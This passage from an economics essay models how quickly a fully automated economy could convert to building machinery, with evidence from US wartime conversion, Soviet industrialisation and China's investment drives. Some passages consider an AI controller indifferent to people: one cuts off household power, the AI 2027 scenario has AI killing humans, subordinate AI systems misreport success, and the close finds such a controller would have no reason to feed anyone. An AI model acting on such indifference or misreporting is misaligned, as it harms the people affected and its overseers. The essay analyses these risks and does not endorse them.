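These figures leave out time spent in queues, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures delays by production time alone. Customers now wait years for turbines and transformers because so many others ordered first. Ignoring queues is reasonable for an economy that has already converted, since it would have enough turbine factories, but during the conversion a shortage of those factories could be what slows growth. The model's capacity limits cover part of this problem, but it has only 71 industries and treats all machinery as one product. Its planner can therefore use a tractor factory to make turbines, which makes the early years look easier than they would be.

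### What people would receive

The model keeps people's living standards at today's level throughout the conversion, so the conversion doesn't require anyone to go hungry. In a second version of the model, people get richer during the conversion.

In one test, consumption grows at a steady rate, but only after the planner spends a year building capacity. The delay is necessary because several industries already supply consumers with everything they make beyond what goes to inputs and repairs. Even when consumption then grows quickly, utilities double in 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

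In the other test, the planner can save no more than a fixed share of GDP, and people consume the rest. Saving here includes the cost of repairs, so the reinvested share is lower. The table shows how long utilities take to double when plants run around the clock, with the time to quadruple in brackets:

| Most that the planner can save | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
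| No limit | 2.4 years (3.8) | 4.1 years (6.0) | 5.6 years (7.8) |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years (4.5) | 4.3 years (6.6) | 5.8 years (8.4) |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years (6.6) | 5.3 years (8.5) | 6.7 years (over 10) |

With no delay, a planner who saved only 20% would double utilities in under six years. Letting people consume half of GDP would put off the first doubling by only about ten weeks. People could therefore have a large share of output during the conversion with very little loss of growth.

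Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because growth is then limited by how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. The planner couldn't save that much at the start. If consumption is held at today's level and saving has no limit, the share saved passes 60% by year two and approaches 90% by year four. A 70% limit therefore hardly matters until utilities have doubled.

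This finding applies only to the first few years. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, growth again equals s times V, so giving people a fixed share of output would slow growth more than it did at first.

A patient population would also have a reason to save more than 50% of GDP. In the model, people who save 60 to 80% consume more within a few years than people who save less, and far more by year eight.

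### Taking fuel from bakeries

Capital is less firmly tied to one use than Fel'dman's model assumes. Weitzman points out that a railway can carry building materials as easily as flour, and a steam turbine can power either a metal-cutting factory or a shoe factory. A controller could therefore speed up the conversion by moving fuel, freight and power from consumer goods to machinery, though this would leave some bakeries idle.

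Whether moving shared inputs out of consumer production is worthwhile for people depends on how much they would lose. If fuel, freight and power make up a quarter of the cost of bread, the controller must give up $4 of bread to free $1 of these inputs. Weitzman thought planners would seldom find this worth doing. In one of Weitzman's examples, planners want to raise an economy's saving from 5% of output to 30%. Even if shared inputs made up half the cost of consumer goods, the planners should leave them in consumer production.

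Those figures suit a developing country. Under full automation, machines multiply so fast that the answer can change. Suppose V is 0.8, the discount rate is 2% and the economy starts with a share of 20%. If η is 2, which means extra consumption loses value quickly, $1 of machines at the start is worth about $3.70 of consumer goods by people's own standards, so they should keep their bread. If η is 1, it is worth about $140 of consumer goods, and they should give up the bread. But Weitzman's formula, like Ramsey's, sets no minimum for food, so following it with η at 1 would mean cuts that many people couldn't survive.

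A controller indifferent to people would place no value on consumer goods such as bread. The 71-industry model doesn't show how fast such a controller could convert the economy, because it requires the planner to maintain consumption. But if homes, shops and restaurants used half of an economy's electricity, cutting them off would immediately double the supply to industry, which would otherwise take at least 2.4 years of growth. The controller would gain less than 2.4 years, because industry would at first lack the machines to use so much power.

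### Pulling down houses

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, mostly in housing, offices, shops and health care. An economy growing at full speed would need far fewer of these. The planner might therefore demolish some buildings and reuse the parts, or convert shops into workshops.

In the model, the planner can demolish things and recover a fraction of the construction, machinery and electronics that went into them. Even if that fraction were 100%, utilities would double only a few months sooner.

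This is partly because people are using most of the buildings. The planner can't take a family's house without lowering its living standard, which the model rules out. Even if it could, houses are mostly made of things that a factory doesn't need. Delaying purchases of durable goods such as cars and fridges hardly helps either, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

Equipment is also unlikely to keep its full value when it moves to another industry. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (1998) studied auctions of equipment from aerospace plants and found that equipment leaving the industry sold for only a third of its replacement cost. The published version (2001) found that other aerospace companies bought more of the equipment than their share of the market for new equipment would suggest, and that the discount remained after allowing for age.

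A low price doesn't prove that a machine is useless elsewhere, since the seller may have had trouble finding the right buyer. In a boom, companies short of machinery would probably have paid more. But these were industrial machines, and a kitchen or hospital ward would be much harder to use in a factory.

### Which way the assumptions push

The model assumes full automation from the first day. In practice, investors would take time to respond and the first robot builders would work more slowly than later ones, so the conversion would be slower than the model suggests. However, the economy would probably have shifted towards robots and machinery before automation was complete, so it might start from a better position than in 2017. Nobody has estimated which effect is larger.

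Holding trade constant underestimates how quickly a single country could convert, because it could import machine tools and turbines. The assumption matters less for the world as a whole, which has nobody to import from. If every country converted at once, each would want to keep its own machine tools. The United States might also lose some of the consumer goods it now buys abroad, and would then have to use more of its own capacity to maintain living standards. A country that already made more machinery for its size would start closer to the right mix.

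The model also assumes 2017 production methods, which could bias the result either way. In the seed model, with 13% of GDP diverted and k at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years when V is 0.6. If factories redesigned around robots raised V to 1.2, it would take 2.8 years. If giving up fossil fuels without improving production methods lowered V to 0.4, it would take 5.8 years.

Assuming perfect planning makes the estimated conversion too fast, at least for a market economy. The planner knows years in advance which industries will run short, and it never builds a steel mill before there is power to run it. A superintelligent controller might plan nearly this well. Private investors would have to guess, while bidding against each other for the same machinery and construction workers.

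Binder expects this bidding to raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that robots would lower wages just as energy and materials became more expensive, and that high interest rates would hurt people with debts. More factory jobs might protect wages for a time, but only for people who could do those jobs. The model requires the planner to keep everyone's consumption at today's level. In a market, investors could outbid households for steel, electricity and building work, and living standards could fall unless a government intervened.

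## Past shifts from consumer goods to factories and weapons

Daniel Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to convert the economy much faster than in the 71-industry model. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, he suggests that a company with superintelligence would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and have the factories make robots. The robots would dig ore, put up buildings and work in new factories, which would make more robots. Kokotajlo bases the pace on American industry in the Second World War and guesses that superintelligent managers could go about five times as fast.

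The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems acting as central planners in special economic zones in 2028. Some of the zones' new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it builds more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. People live on a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the AI kills them because they are in its way.

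Kokotajlo guesses a multiplier of five because the best industrialists are far faster than other good ones, so human managers are probably nowhere near the limit. He argues that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. No one can check the multiplier yet, but the wartime record he applies it to is well documented.

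### Car factories at war

American carmakers were reluctant to convert to weapons production. They had a boom year in 1941, and they argued that only a small part of their equipment could make weapons. Field (2018) says they were wrong about the equipment, in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*. The head of the car workers' union complained that the union had proposed conversion a year earlier, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*.

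After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government banned car sales without a permit from 1 January 1942 and stopped car production on 22 February. Americans had bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941. San Jose State University puts sales at under 223,000 in 1942 and at 139 in 1943. Ending production also freed materials, since the car industry had used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber in 1939.

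Carmakers in the Detroit area prepared to lay off 250,000 workers during the months of retooling. By September 1942, seven months after car production stopped, about 570,000 people were making munitions in car and body plants. The Twentieth Century, a history blog, compares this with a peak of 514,360 employees in June 1941.

The factories kept most of their general-purpose machines but melted down many of the specialised tools and dies. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, described plants that switched to war production with virtually no new machine tools, although the new products were much harder to make. A connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine needed 93 operations, compared with 25 for one in a Cadillac.

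Purpose-built factories took longer. Trainor recounts in *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II* that Ford broke ground for the bomber plant in the spring of 1941 but didn't reach a rate of one bomber an hour until mid-1944. Even then, Field notes, many new aircraft flew straight to modification centres, where mechanics replaced equipment because the assembly line couldn't keep up with the military's design changes.

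### From bombers to robots

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates how many robots converted car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the factories produce half as much by weight after conversion, they could make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks this might take less than five years.

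In the online discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo reached a similar figure for a world without superintelligence. He assumed output would rise tenfold every year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He guessed the same increase would take about one year with superintelligence in charge.

Wartime aircraft production grew more slowly than that. The United States built 6,086 aircraft in 1940 and 96,318 in 1944, so output doubled about once a year. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes almost 17 doublings, which would take nearly 17 years at the wartime rate and more than three years at five times that rate. Counting aircraft understates the growth, because later ones were larger and more complex. But even if output had tripled every year, reaching a billion robots a year would take about two years with a fivefold speed-up, twice as long as Kokotajlo's guess.

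Before Pearl Harbor, engineers had also finished designing every important American warplane of the period, so the factories only had to build them. Robot makers don't yet have a comparable finished design. A reader of Todd's estimate added that robots have far more parts per kilogram than cars, so they would need more machine time, as aircraft engines did in 1942.

Tesla has started a small conversion of this kind. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) reports that the company stopped building the two cars in Fremont, California, on 9 May 2026 to make room for its Optimus robots. Workers removed the old line in 46 days, according to EVANNEX's *The Model S and X Are Gone*. Musk wants the new plant to make a million robots a year, but InsideEVs notes that there is no firm date. Emptying a car factory is evidently quick, and most of the wait is for new machines and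 a finished design.

### Machine tools and rubber

The machine-tool industry nearly held up the whole American war effort. Its many small firms were unwilling to expand because the military had abruptly cancelled its orders after the First World War and might do so again. Buyers also waited to order tools until they had won contracts of their own.

Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, explain how the government enabled toolmakers to run at full capacity before they had customers. A public body, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid 30% of the price of a tool in advance and promised to buy it if nobody else did. The scheme covered almost $2 billion of orders and lost less than 1% of that. It reportedly cut the time needed to produce a four-engine bomber by six months.

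Those six months support Kokotajlo's argument, because a planner who knew what every factory would need could have ordered the tools at the start. The year that carmakers spent resisting also supports it. Better management could have saved much of the time the conversion took, but it couldn't have made a lathe cut steel five times as fast.

Planners also overcame a raw material shortage. By early 1942 Japan had captured the source of 97% of America's rubber. The US government built 51 synthetic rubber plants, and output rose more than thirtyfold between 1941 and 1945. Kokotajlo says he has looked into several minerals proposed as bottlenecks for robots and found none serious enough to change his forecast. The rubber programme is a good precedent for that view, but chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the plants still took years to build.

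Bossie and Mason find that the government's role grew with the size of the change. Private firms made most of the investment in steel, a familiar industry, while the government paid for most aircraft plants and all the synthetic rubber plants. Officials had expected markets to provide the investment and took over when firms would not accept the risk.

This rapid shift was inefficient. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculates that productivity across manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, even though workers got better at making each particular ship or aircraft. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) attributes the fall to the sudden change of products, along with shortages, hoarding and repeated production stoppages. An automated economy that changed its products as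 abruptly might also lose efficiency, which the model of 71 industries leaves out.

### What Americans gave up

The share of American output going to war rose from less than 2% in 1939 to 40% in 1944, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a study from the National Defense University. Most of the increase came after Pearl Harbor, and Field dates the peak of the economic effort to November 1943, less than two years after the attack.

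Consumption fell much less than these figures suggest, because the economy was growing fast. On VoxEU, the economic historian Price Fishback reports that output per person peaked during the war at 67% above its 1940 level. If 40% of that went to the war, the amount left per person was almost exactly equal to total output per person in 1940.

Historians disagree about whether people were worse off. Calculated with official prices, consumption per person did not change between 1941 and 1944. But those prices don't reflect the poorer quality of goods, the difficulty of getting rationed ones, or the absence of others, such as new cars. Fishback writes that, after correcting for these problems, people consumed less throughout the war than in 1940. Robert Higgs, in estimates on the Future of Freedom Foundation's website, finds that consumption per person fell for two years and had not fully recovered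 when the war ended.

The extra output also required sacrifices. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, finds that idle resources mattered little once the country was at war, even though almost a tenth of the workforce had been unemployed in 1940. Factory workers' average week rose from 38 hours to 45, and teenagers left school to take jobs. The government drafted millions of men at about two-thirds of an unskilled worker's pay, and more than 400,000 Americans died.

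The United States also spent far more on weapons than on factories. The Defense Plant Corporation spent $7.8 billion and paid for about a third of the country's new plant and equipment, which implies a total of about $23 billion, compared with about $180 billion for munitions. The war is therefore good evidence of how quickly a government can take output away from consumers, but it is little evidence about an economy that reinvests most of what it makes.

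After the war, the country went back to consumer goods almost as quickly. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars grew from 2.2% of manufacturing in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% by 1948.

### Fel'dman's rule

The Soviet Union did try to put its output into factories. Its planners had Fel'dman's model before them in 1928. If λ is the fraction of new machines that goes back to the machine-making factories, and each of those factories produces V times its own value in machines a year, then

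growth rate of machine-making = λ × V

The rest of the economy eventually grows at the same rate, and the reinvested share s settles at λ, whatever its starting value.

Raising λ leaves people with fewer goods at first, and how long this lasts depends on V. In the earlier example, where planners raised λ from one-fifth to four-fifths with V at 0.8, people had fewer goods for four and a half years. At a V of 0.3, which is more plausible for an economy that needs workers, they would have fewer for 12 years. If the same change had begun in 1928, Soviet citizens would have had fewer goods until 1940, a year before Germany invaded.

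Nintil, a blog that reviews the evidence on Soviet growth, summarizes Stalin's approach this way. Others in Moscow doubted that it would work. According to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, the economist V. A. Bazarov argued that investment and growth would have to slow down. He assumed, among other things, that a socialist government could not push consumption below its level under the tsars.

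### The five-year plans

Stalin's government was willing to cut household consumption's share of output sharply. The economist Abram Bergson later estimated that it fell from about 80% in 1928 to just over half in 1937, while gross investment rose from about 13% to 26%. Western estimates put Soviet growth between 1928 and 1940 at 5 or 6% a year, less than half the official rate.

Most of the movement of workers from farms to industry happened during the first Soviet five-year plan, from 1928 to 1932, but about four-fifths of the rise in national income from 1913 to 1940 came between 1934 and 1937.

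To feed the growing cities and pay for foreign machinery, the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain, exporting about 5 million tonnes in 1931. Between 1931 and 1933, famine killed at least 5 million people, with the worst losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and some estimates are above 8 million. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost about half of its horses. Many of the new tractors therefore only replaced horses, so they count as making up for wear rather than as reinvestment.

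Historians still disagree about whether the policy raised living standards for those who survived. On Bergson's figures, consumption per person was no higher in 1937 than in 1928. Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* that heavy industry sped up growth in the 1930s and improved living standards, especially for peasants who moved to cities. He estimates that consumption per person rose by around a fifth. He also finds that collectivisation did little for growth. If that is right, the state could have built most of the factories without the famine.

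The plan was badly flawed. According to *Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, planners produced successive versions, nearly all with more investment, faster wage rises and lower industrial prices than the last. These targets were compatible only because the planners assumed an enormous increase in output per worker. Few people could safely object. Lewin writes in *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* that in 1930 an opinion about growth rates could lead to a trial and prison, and a few years later to a death sentence.

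Rearmament took a growing share of Soviet output in the late 1930s, and then the Second World War interrupted the country's investment programme. The Soviet Union went on investing heavily after the war, but growth slowed in the 1960s and dropped sharply after 1970. By then few farm workers were left to move into industry, and new machines without new workers added less and less to output.

### China's two investment drives

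China pushed its reinvested share higher than the Soviet Union had, and much faster. Official figures show net investment rising from 25% of net output in 1957 to 44% in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state collected grain based on those reports. The famine that followed killed between 15 and 45 million people. The government had to cut investment, and by 1962 the share had fallen to about 10%.

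The second drive was slower and far less brutal. Gross investment rose from about 34% of GDP in 2000 to a peak of 47% in 2011. If replacing worn-out buildings and equipment took 16% of GDP, as it does in the United States, net investment peaked at about 37% of net output, six times the present American share. State-owned banks paid savers low interest and lent the money to companies and local governments, and families saved heavily because public pensions and health insurance were limited. People still became much richer, because the economy grew faster than consumption's share of it fell.

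By 2024 investment was back to its 2007 share of about 40% of GDP, but the economy grew by only 5% that year, compared with 14% in 2007. Each percentage point of growth therefore took investment equal to about 8% of GDP in 2024, up from about 3% in 2007.

Some of that decline reflects waste, including empty apartments and roads with little traffic. Some would have happened anyway, because China had already copied many of the rich world's methods and its working-age population had stopped growing. The ratio doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and 2007 was an unusually good year. Still, the decline fits the earlier calculation that extra capital achieves little when the number of workers is fixed.

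### How the cases compare

| Case | What rose | Start | Peak | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | War spending | Under 2% (1939) | 40% (1944) | 5 years |
| Soviet Union | Gross investment | 13% (1928) | 26% (1937) | 9 years |
| China, Great Leap Forward | Net investment | 25% (1957) | 44% (1959) | 2 years |
| China, recent decades | Gross investment | 34% (2000) | 47% (2011) | 11 years |

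The shares measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. But none reached half of output, so a controller that reinvested 90% or more would go far beyond any of these cases.

Speed alone doesn't explain the suffering, since the American shift was faster than the Soviet one and caused no hunger at home. American output rose enough to supply the war without cutting deeply into consumption. The Soviet and Chinese governments took food from farmers who had little to spare, before the new factories could produce anything in return. An automated economy could follow the American pattern if it kept consumption level and reinvested only the growth in output. It could do this because running existing plants day and night would quickly raise output, as longer working hours did in the 1940s.

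The shifts also ended for different reasons. The American shift ended with victory in the war, famine forced China to scale back in the early 1960s, and China's later boom faded as returns fell. Full automation would remove one cause of falling returns, the shortage of workers, but a planner could still build the wrong things.

Some of these difficulties would carry over. Machine tools would probably be scarce at first, and a factory would lose months of output when it switched products. A superintelligent planner should make fewer mistakes than Stalin's planners did, and it would have no reason to jail its forecasters. But it would still depend on reports from the systems beneath it, and if those systems benefited from reporting success, it could be misled as the officials who collected China's grain were.

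Rulers have needed people's cooperation, which limited how badly they could treat them, but that limit might not hold in an economy run by a superintelligence. Roosevelt needed votes, soldiers and willing workers, while Stalin needed people to run the steel mills. Soviet rationing in the early 1930s gave the most food to workers in important industries and hardly any to peasants, who starved even though the state depended on their grain. A controller with enough robots would not depend on anyone's work, so it would have no practical reason to feed people, including workers in important industries.
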